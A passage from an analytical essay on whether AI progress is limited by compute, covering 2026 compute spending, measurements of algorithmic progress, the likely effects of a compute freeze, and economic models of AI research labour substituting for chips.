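The commitments are also a bet on future demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for the capacity while its customers can leave at any time. Total spending can also rise because compute is becoming more plentiful. Axios described the cost of computing as plummeting while usage grew even faster, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox. Companies also list nearly every risk in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one that was left out.

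Better evidence comes from how much companies will pay to get compute immediately, what they give up to keep it, and what they do with any they have to spare. These differ depending on whether the compute is used for serving customers, running experiments or training new models.

### Serving customers

Compute for serving customers was scarce in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, even though better chips would normally lower it. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025.

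TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item on a company filing, reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term compute. The company paid considerably more for this than the same compute would have cost on contracts of several years. The amount it bought is stronger evidence that compute is a constraint than the higher price, since short contracts often cost more. About half the quarter's bill went on capacity that Anthropic could have bought for less by waiting.

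Anthropic also had plenty of money. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. But it was short of chips in working data centres, and it could not buy more of those immediately.

Even so, demand was also limiting Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter while its compute bill grew by 77%. If a lack of servers had been its only problem, it would have sold the extra capacity as soon as it arrived. Mowshowitz attributes the slower revenue growth mostly to customers liking its models less than its rivals' models, and possibly to a seasonal dip.

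The capacity to serve customers is also growing faster than counts of chips suggest. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and in newer machines that speed has improved more than the speed of arithmetic.

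Memory is one reason supply cannot rise faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% at the start of 2024. A memory shortage could explain this rise, but so could designers putting more memory on each chip.

Sites for the chips are scarce as well. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion that lenders provided for a building programme Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders were readily available, particularly when Google or Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss. Suitable sites were harder to find, because each needs a large power connection, permits, equipment and an experienced builder. Anthropic spread the programme over five sites, partly so that several developers could build at once. Financing may become harder to get later,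 since the largest cloud companies were on course, by the end of 2026, to invest more than their operations brought in.

A pause on AI research would not remove these bottlenecks, but during it builders could keep connecting sites to the grid and memory factories could catch up with their orders. Such a shortage makes chips more likely to build up during a pause, as long as customers keep paying for existing models.

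### Experiments

Researchers' demand for compute is harder to observe because experiments aren't sold. But companies give some indication of how much they value research compute when they keep chips for research that they could have used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, from whom it earned $4.5 billion. Each dollar of compute for customers therefore brought in about $1.67. If more customers were waiting, Anthropic gave up roughly that much revenue for every dollar of compute it kept for research, so it must have considered the research worth more than that.

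Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival, and equally capable models, might do research about 1.9 times as fast. This works out to about 43% faster research for each doubling of compute, assuming every doubling has the same proportional effect. If the estimate is right, a cap on research compute would slow a company noticeably.

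However, the estimate doesn't show that AI is compute-constrained in the sense of the earlier test, because Parrack's faster company uses its extra chips to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Labour and compute therefore both increase.

A study of Anthropic that METR published in October 2026 has the same ambiguity. According to Globaia's summary, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI's help to researchers accounted for about 80% of the increase. So progress can speed up a great deal without a matching increase in the size of training runs, but the AI that helps the researchers also needs chips. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies'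 models are included.

### Training new models

The case for a compute shortage is weakest for final training runs. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large run might use 40% of that. All of OpenAI's chips together would therefore do about 7 × 10^20 useful operations a second. They could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in eight or nine days, and could complete a run about thirty times as large in nine months.

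No company would do this, because it would have to stop serving customers and testing ideas. But a company could do a larger run whenever it thinks the model would justify cutting back on that work. OpenAI has mostly decided it wouldn't, given that final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024.

One reason is that larger training runs had become disappointing. Redwood Research wrote in 2025 that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the models with the largest known initial training on text, didn't seem much better than models that had used far less compute. Companies may have been running out of good text, or additional text of reasonable quality may have helped less than before. Better methods then became a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models allowed about $20 million of initial training and $2 million of later training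 to match what had previously taken $200 million of initial training and $2 million of later training. In China, DeepSeek trained the strong model DeepSeek-V3 on a modest budget.

The later stage of training, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, was short of useful problems. Redwood Research guessed that companies already had enough compute to increase this kind of training to around thirty times what OpenAI had used for its o3 model, and called the unused capacity an overhang. This overhang existed in 2025 without any pause, and Redwood Research expected companies to use it up fairly soon as they built more practice problems. They seem to have done so, at least in part, without the sudden leap that people fear after a pause. But they did so gradually, as they acquired the problems, so the episode is only weak evidence about what would happen if a company had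 the problems ready and suddenly gained the chips.

xAI's behaviour is better evidence of a company with compute to spare. It had the equivalent of about 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and in 2026 it rented a site with about 300,000 of them to Anthropic. Even though it was expanding Colossus 2 at the same time, a company that thought compute was the main thing holding back its own models would hardly have let a competitor have so much.

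Similarly, companies with more compute are not always ahead in AI. Google owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at programming with agents. Meta owned more AI chips than OpenAI rented, and was still trying to catch up. Neither comparison is quite fair, because both companies use many of their chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google also rents many out. But Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and was competing with it on roughly equal terms a few months later.

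Compute still matters for training. The techniques that reduced the compute needed for final training runs required additional experiments, so some of the demand for compute moved from training to research. In 2026 the leading companies seem to be short of compute overall, most obviously for serving customers, and the size of the final run depends largely on how they choose to divide what they have.

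### What the gap between America and China shows

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads by only a few months in AI research. Epoch AI found a similar gap in cybersecurity. The best model that anyone can download, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from China, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

It is tempting to conclude that compute matters little, because nine times the compute buys only half a year. But half a year is a long time in this field. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and if algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold. A company with 3.5 times less compute than its rival but equally good algorithms would then be

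log(3.5) ÷ log(15) = 0.46 years

behind, or about five and a half months. Parrack gives 3.5 as the advantage of a leading American company over its Chinese counterpart, which is smaller than the national ratio partly because several American companies share the country's chips. The calculation comes close to the gap that Epoch AI measured. A ninefold difference would give about ten months, so the compute of individual companies predicts the gap better than national totals do.

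The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how far compute determines capability. Chinese companies might have somewhat worse algorithms, in which case compute explains less of the gap. They might also be closer to American companies than their compute alone would allow, because they can learn from American models. Parrack warns that copying algorithms, stealing finished models or training on their outputs could remove much of the American lead overnight. Even a company that does none of these things benefits from seeing which ideas worked. Epoch AI points out that if most research compute goes to exploration, a competitor that knows the results can reproduce them with a fraction of the compute.

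A leader can therefore badly need compute even when a follower is close behind, because the leader has to run the experiments that fail. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that a country with several times the compute will automatically be years ahead in capability. At the rate the world's stock of chips grew in 2025, a ninefold advantage equals about two years of growth, yet the models are only months apart.

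Compute makes a much larger difference to how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

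## Whether algorithms improve in jumps, and how far their gains depend on scale

The calculations so far are based on algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, on average. Either steady small improvements or a few breakthroughs separated by long quiet periods could produce that average. The case for keeping AI limited by compute holds only if algorithms improve in jumps.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

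Researchers usually infer how efficient algorithms are from finished models. They choose a level of capability and compare how much training compute older and newer models needed to reach it.

Few tests can measure AI progress over many years, because systems often go from failing a test to acing it within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests to put models that never took the same test on a single scale. It assigns each model a capability score and each test a difficulty score, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it.

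They then separated algorithms from compute with a simple formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

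The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The central estimate also rose to 9 when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Other current estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was a factor of 10 a year, counting the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also found that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The threefold yearly gain, from Ho et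 al. (2024), is now towards the low end. That paper found that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

These estimates are not much use for detecting jumps. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The obvious explanation is that the two companies had different methods all along. If algorithms had really improved fivefold in that month, the same rate over a year would improve them about 244 million-fold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that differences between developers are large. It found that progress shared by the whole field had made training 7.5 times as efficient, while developers differed by up to 61 times in the compute they needed for the same capability. A jump in the public record may therefore only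 mean that a company with better methods has released a model.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can measure what each innovation contributes to a modern model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They started with a very small Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. In each experiment they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

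Most components made little difference to the compute needed. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships) by 1.17. Different schedules for slowing down learning during training changed the compute needed by less than 5%. The largest reductions were by factors of 1.87, from moving the step that keeps numbers inside the network at a manageable size, and 1.67, from a better procedure for adjusting the parameters.

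The savings were also smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 at once, which should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55 if the separate savings multiplied. It rose by a factor of only 1.33. When they also reversed the switch to the Transformer, the separate savings implied a factor of 21.7, but the measured one was 7.9. They suspect that components work best with others from the same era. If so, combining the gains reported in separate papers exaggerates progress.

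Some innovations are hard to test on such a small model, so the team took estimates for them from other papers. These were factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. With these included, the combined factor was about 76, far below the 22,000 the team was trying to explain.

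### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones. The scaling law introduced earlier shows how this can happen:

error = floor + k × C^(−γ)

This k is different from the k in Ho and colleagues' formula. An innovation that only lowers k reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, while one that raises γ makes error fall faster as compute grows, so it saves a larger factor at larger scales.

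The main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. The team trained both at a range of sizes and found a scaling exponent, γ, of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. A Transformer with components from 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so the later improvements hardly changed how well the Transformer scales.

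If the two designs reach the same error, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's is

saving = constant × C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ constant × C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the saving by about 2.4. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9 to 29 as the team chose a stricter target for the error.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text had a similar effect. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected it with a model called Chinchilla, and recommended increasing model size and text at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues give formulas for both rules, which produce the following figures:

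| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Saving from the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion pieces of text | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion pieces | 1.2× |
| 10^22 operations | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion pieces | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion pieces | 3.4× |
| 10^24 operations | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion pieces | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion pieces | 18× |

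A company working at 10^20 operations would have saved less than a fifth of its compute by making this correction, and might have attributed the difference to chance. At 10^24 operations the same correction saves about 94%, even if nobody discovers anything new in between.

### What the 88% figure depends on

Gundlach and colleagues used these curves to reconstruct progress up to 2023. They extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which was the trend for notable models by then, though the largest models used much more. At that scale the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saved a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The first two changes account for

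ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln(3,360) = 88%

of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural one for gains that multiply. The result is still 6.5 times short of 22,000. Better data or many small innovations could make up the difference, but so could a modest error in the exponents.

The extrapolation is enormous. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested what would happen if the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller. Even when they held the curves to the measured results at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned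 LSTM might close some of the gap. (An earlier version of the paper extended the curves to about 10^23 operations and got a total above 20,000, a figure that still circulates.)

The evidence for the exact share is therefore weak, but there is stronger evidence that a few changes account for most of the gain. The two changes still accounted for more than half of it throughout the 25% test. Other researchers, without extrapolating this far, had also estimated that Transformers were tens of times more efficient than earlier designs.

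The paper also shows that the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts models and change nothing else. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they stay twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The measured rate can therefore be high even if nobody has found a better algorithm for years.

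### DeepSeek-V3 and progress with less compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues divided innovations in a similar way. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about as much at any scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with a lot of compute. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts models by a factor of 7 to 11, and classed both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they examined each cut the number of operations by less than a factor of 2, although one also made training 2 to 4 times as fast by using the chips' memory better.

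Sanderson and colleagues' main case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained under American restrictions on chip exports. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. The researchers concluded that models could keep improving even if the supply of compute froze.

The DeepSeek case supports a weaker conclusion than that. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a later article by a member of the same team, points out that DeepSeek's most important techniques were compute-dependent. DeepSeek's training run was smaller than Meta's, but it still had to be large for the techniques to help. The comparison with Meta also reflects other differences, including chips, data and DeepSeek's use of less precise arithmetic.

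Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two techniques they had classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse, reaching only 52% and 67% of the baseline's efficiency. In the larger model they reached 96% and 93%. This fits the idea that the benefit appears with scale, but neither technique beat the baseline at either size. Three compute-independent techniques together improved efficiency by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, although the label implies that their gains shouldn't depend on scale. The two models are too close in size to show what would happen in one a thousand times as large.

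### Better data and missing innovations

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and critics have questioned whether this captures what matters. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that nobody wants better text prediction for its own sake, and that much recent progress has come from later stages of training. Forethought accepts the main finding for text prediction and thinks Gundlach and colleagues may have understated it. They used a constant factor of 2 for the saving from mixture-of-experts models, but one other study put it at 7 times with 10^22 operations and another at 20 times with 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the saving, but in both it grows with compute. Mixture-of-experts would then be a third important scale-dependent change, in addition to the two that Gundlach and colleagues found.

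*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. It argues that faster estimates often count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the connections between them become a bottleneck, so it can use only 40% of their power instead of 60%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, the company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% should not count it again. Such gains are also limited, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's power.

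As a check, the essay considers nanochat, a small program that trains a model to match OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training the nanochat model costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware could have cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning methods by 5, engineering by 2.5 and better data by 8. The split is a guess, but it shows that the cost can fall this far without dramatic improvements in learning methods.

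A commenter on the essay objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while recent Chinese models use dozens of others. A member of the team replied that the paper covers 2012 to 2023 and that many of those techniques came later. The reply is fair, but it means the 88% figure is weak evidence about the past three years.

Better data seems to be the most important omission. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for whatever compute doesn't explain, because most of it comes from better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest methods by 3.7.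 Using both reduced it by about 15, not the 44 expected from multiplying the two, so these gains overlapped too.

Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from many improvements in method, which mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data improved results with a little compute and worsened them with a lot. Gains can therefore shrink or grow with scale, and nobody has repeated these experiments near the size of a current leading model.

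### When a breakthrough makes progress abrupt

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". This supports the premise that algorithms improve in jumps, but a jump in methods need not cause a jump in capability. If an innovation saves more as compute grows, its effect on capability depends on when people adopt it.

An algorithmic idea can make progress more abrupt if developers find it late, as the Chinchilla correction illustrates. If developers had adopted it when their largest runs used 10^20 operations, they would have gained a factor of 1.2 immediately and the rest gradually as their runs grew. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule up to 10^24 operations and then switched would have gained a factor of 18 in one step. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows which rule many developers used.

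The Transformer combined a step with a gradual gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with the compute typical of 2017 it already saved a factor of about 77 over an LSTM, and that the saving had grown to several hundred by 2023. At a threefold gain each year, a factor of 77 is about four years of algorithmic progress. It is less impressive when compute is included. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, the jump is worth

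log(77) ÷ log(12) = 1.7 years

and Sanderson and colleagues' range of 20 to 50 gives 1.2 to 1.6 years. An LSTM given 77 times as much compute would lose about a quarter of its excess error. So what may be the most important algorithmic advance of the past decade falls far short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a similar pattern inside AI companies. In a passage Josephson quotes, he wrote that every leading company often finds improvements of around 1.2x, sometimes around 2x, and very occasionally around 10x. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold improvement equals eleven months of growth. Gaining that overnight would give a company a large advantage, but it would be less of a surprise than the word "breakthrough" suggests.

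### Whether reasoning training was a jump

The best recent candidate for a jump is the training behind reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 models in September 2024. Developers train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's cost comparison, given earlier, implies that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have. Reasoning models also cost more to run, because they write at length before answering.

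Ho and colleagues' capability scale gives a rough measure of the jump. Among the notable models they list, the best from before September 2024 was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, which scored 1.81. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 three months later. The most capable models had been improving by about 0.35 a year, so a model on trend would have scored about 1.90. The extra 0.26 equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. That is close to the eleven months of progress that a tenfold gain in effective compute would bring, although both figures are approximate.

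Progress on this scale also sped up. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the most capable models and found that the yearly gain nearly doubled, from 0.352 to 0.689. On METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, the doubling time similarly fell from about seven months to four. Measured against the faster rate, o1-mini was only about three months ahead of the trend.

The timing doesn't quite fit an explanation based on reasoning training alone, because the best-fitting date for the break was April 2024, about five months before o1. The method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time when Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data that had none. They treat it as a way to flag changes for closer study.

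The gains were also uneven between subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of compute for initial training. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still held almost exactly for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. This looks more like steady improvement in one area than a single jump across all of them.

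Reasoning training probably also became useful only once there was enough compute. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds, and Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI thinks the technique would have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit of Transformers changes with scale, but nobody has done the same for reasoning training, so its dependence on compute remains a plausible guess.

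Reasoning training seems to have brought a jump equal to several months of progress, followed by faster progress as companies did more of it. The jump might have been larger if companies had not needed to build up their practice problems gradually.

### What a freeze on compute would do

Suppose governments froze the size of the largest training runs but allowed research on algorithms to continue. Known techniques would stop yielding larger savings, because the savings grow only as runs get larger. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case with the formula

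capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Researchers who raise A to 40 during the freeze gain nothing, because T is still 10. If T then rises to 40, capability jumps to 1,600. Without the research it would have risen to only 400. In this case the freeze hides all of the researchers' progress, and lifting it releases everything at once.

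Real algorithms depend less on scale. In Patel and Han's experiments, efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.57 a year with compute fixed at 10^19 operations. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which used about the same training compute but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. It estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Some of this gain may come from training on the output of larger models, which would be harder during a freeze if developers ran out of better models to learn from.

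Forethought used the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much a freeze on training compute would slow efficiency gains. Between 2017 and 2025, training efficiency doubled about every seven months for runs that kept growing. If runs had been held at 10^18 operations, it would have doubled about every thirteen months, and almost all of that gain came from the Transformer. A freeze that began after the Transformer's invention would therefore have allowed much less progress. These estimates cover small runs and old techniques, so they are only a loose guide to a freeze at today's scale.

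New ideas might also be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment but prove valuable in a large one. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who thinks people can often extrapolate from small experiments and notes that algorithmic progress did not slow when only a few groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. This is true, but it also means that a freeze at current sizes would leave plenty of room for discovery. The larger of the original Transformers needed only about 2 × 10^19 operations to match competing models that had used far more, and a current leading run is more than ten million times as large.

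Researchers would probably also change what they look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past innovations may have favoured large training runs because everyone expected runs to keep growing. During a freeze, companies would have more reason to look for methods and data that help at a fixed size. Progress would then be faster than the historical record implies, and when the freeze ended there would be fewer unused ideas that needed extra compute.

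Some ideas would probably be waiting when a pause ended. In the earlier example, a company had enough chips after a three-year pause for a run 64 times as large as its last. That is a step of 1.8 orders of magnitude, or about 20 months of progress at the old rate. Suppose researchers had meanwhile found one idea whose saving grows with compute as fast as the Transformer's did. Making the run 64 times as large would multiply that saving by 64^0.39, or about 5. The total step would then be a factor of about 320, or 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is about 28 months of progress at the old rate. Assuming they would find one such idea in three years is generous, since the field has found perhaps one in a decade.

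Stopping research during the pause would not entirely remove the problem. Forethought argues that an idea worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if first applied years later with much more compute. The idea would also be easier to notice, since even a badly built Transformer would decisively beat an LSTM at today's scale. So if chips accumulated while nobody worked on algorithms, ideas missed during the pause could produce larger jumps afterwards.

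Those steps would still take time, because developers would have little evidence about which ideas work at full scale. They could risk trying several at once, but training runs are expensive, and changes that help separately often help less when combined. A cautious company would increase the size of its runs in stages, testing as it went, which would spread the gain over several models.

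## Whether more research effort can make up for a shortage of compute

A company that comes out of a pause with plenty of chips still has to work out which ideas are worth a large training run. Until recently, how fast a company could do this depended partly on how many good researchers it employed. AI systems now do a growing share of the work. If they come to do nearly all of it, a company could have far more research labour than people could supply, while its stock of chips stayed the same.

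Progress might then speed up enormously, because each improvement in software would make the AI researchers better or let the company run more of them. People in the field call this accelerating progress without additional chips a software intelligence explosion. But progress might stall, with millions of AI researchers waiting for chips to test their ideas on. The case for continuing AI work so that progress stays gradual depends on something like the second outcome. If labour can easily replace compute, progress could become abrupt even if nobody ever pauses.

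### A formula for the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, and both sides of this debate use it:

speed = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here speed is the pace at which algorithms improve, L is research labour (human and AI together) and K is compute for research. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much labour matters at the start. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input can replace the other, and is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), by σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

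Suppose a = 0.5, ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1. With ten times the labour, L^ρ is 10^−0.2, or 0.63. The average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power of −5 gives a speed of 2.8 times today's. A hundred times the labour gives a speed of 6 times today's. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the speed approaches 0.5^−5 = 32, so with these values no number of AI researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast as today without more chips.

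The ceiling moves a great deal with ρ. These are the speeds for other values, still with a = 0.5 and compute fixed:

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
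| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |

When ρ is below zero, labour and compute are complements, and whichever is scarce eventually limits progress. At zero, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas, and fixed compute no longer puts a ceiling on output. Above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

People who know AI research well disagree about where it belongs in this table. Five AI company employees guessed that 900 times the labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to values of ρ between about −1 and −0.07.

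The weight a gets less attention than ρ but can matter just as much. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if a = 0.7 and about 6 if a = 0.3. In a company that divides its budget well, a is roughly labour's share of research spending. If such a company spends five times as much on research compute as on researchers, it would have a = 1/6 and, with the same ρ, a ceiling of about 2.5.

### Harder ideas and the chips that AI researchers need

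Research can speed up at first and still run down, because the easy improvements go first. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this with the formula above:

rate of improvement in A = constant × A^φ × effort^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and effort is the result of the first formula. If φ (phi) is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. With chips fixed and AI doing the research, they show that growth becomes explosive in these cases:

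- σ above 1: when φ + λ is more than 1
- σ equal to 1: when φ + (labour's weight × λ) is more than 1
- σ below 1: only when φ is more than 1

If φ is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and the weight is 0.5, again for illustration, the first sum is 1.1, which gives an explosion, and the second is 0.8, which doesn't. In the third case φ is too small, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find. A φ above 1 would mean that even a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So whether an explosion happens in their model depends almost entirely on σ.

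AI researchers also need chips to run. In the same model, the number of copies a company can run is the compute it sets aside for them, multiplied by A and divided by the compute one copy needs. Better algorithms increase the number of copies, which creates the feedback. But with chips fixed, a company that wants more copies before its algorithms improve has to take compute away from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat compute for running AI researchers and compute for experiments as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, training compute and data.

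People could be the scarce input instead of compute. Tadepalli sets aside shortages of experimental compute and models only how AI labour replaces human labour. In this model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Tasks are complements, so if people still have to do some of them, adding AI labour to the rest helps less and less.

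### The case that compute will bind

Economists at Epoch AI made the best-known argument for a compute limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes them as saying that nobody had a good estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI research, but that inputs in other parts of the economy are commonly complements. They cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which they thought was low enough to stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

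Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece, could not tell where the tenfold figure came from. He calculated that the estimated σ of 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, would mean research could never go more than about 6 times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed. Because ideas get harder to find, progress would slow again after it approached the ceiling.

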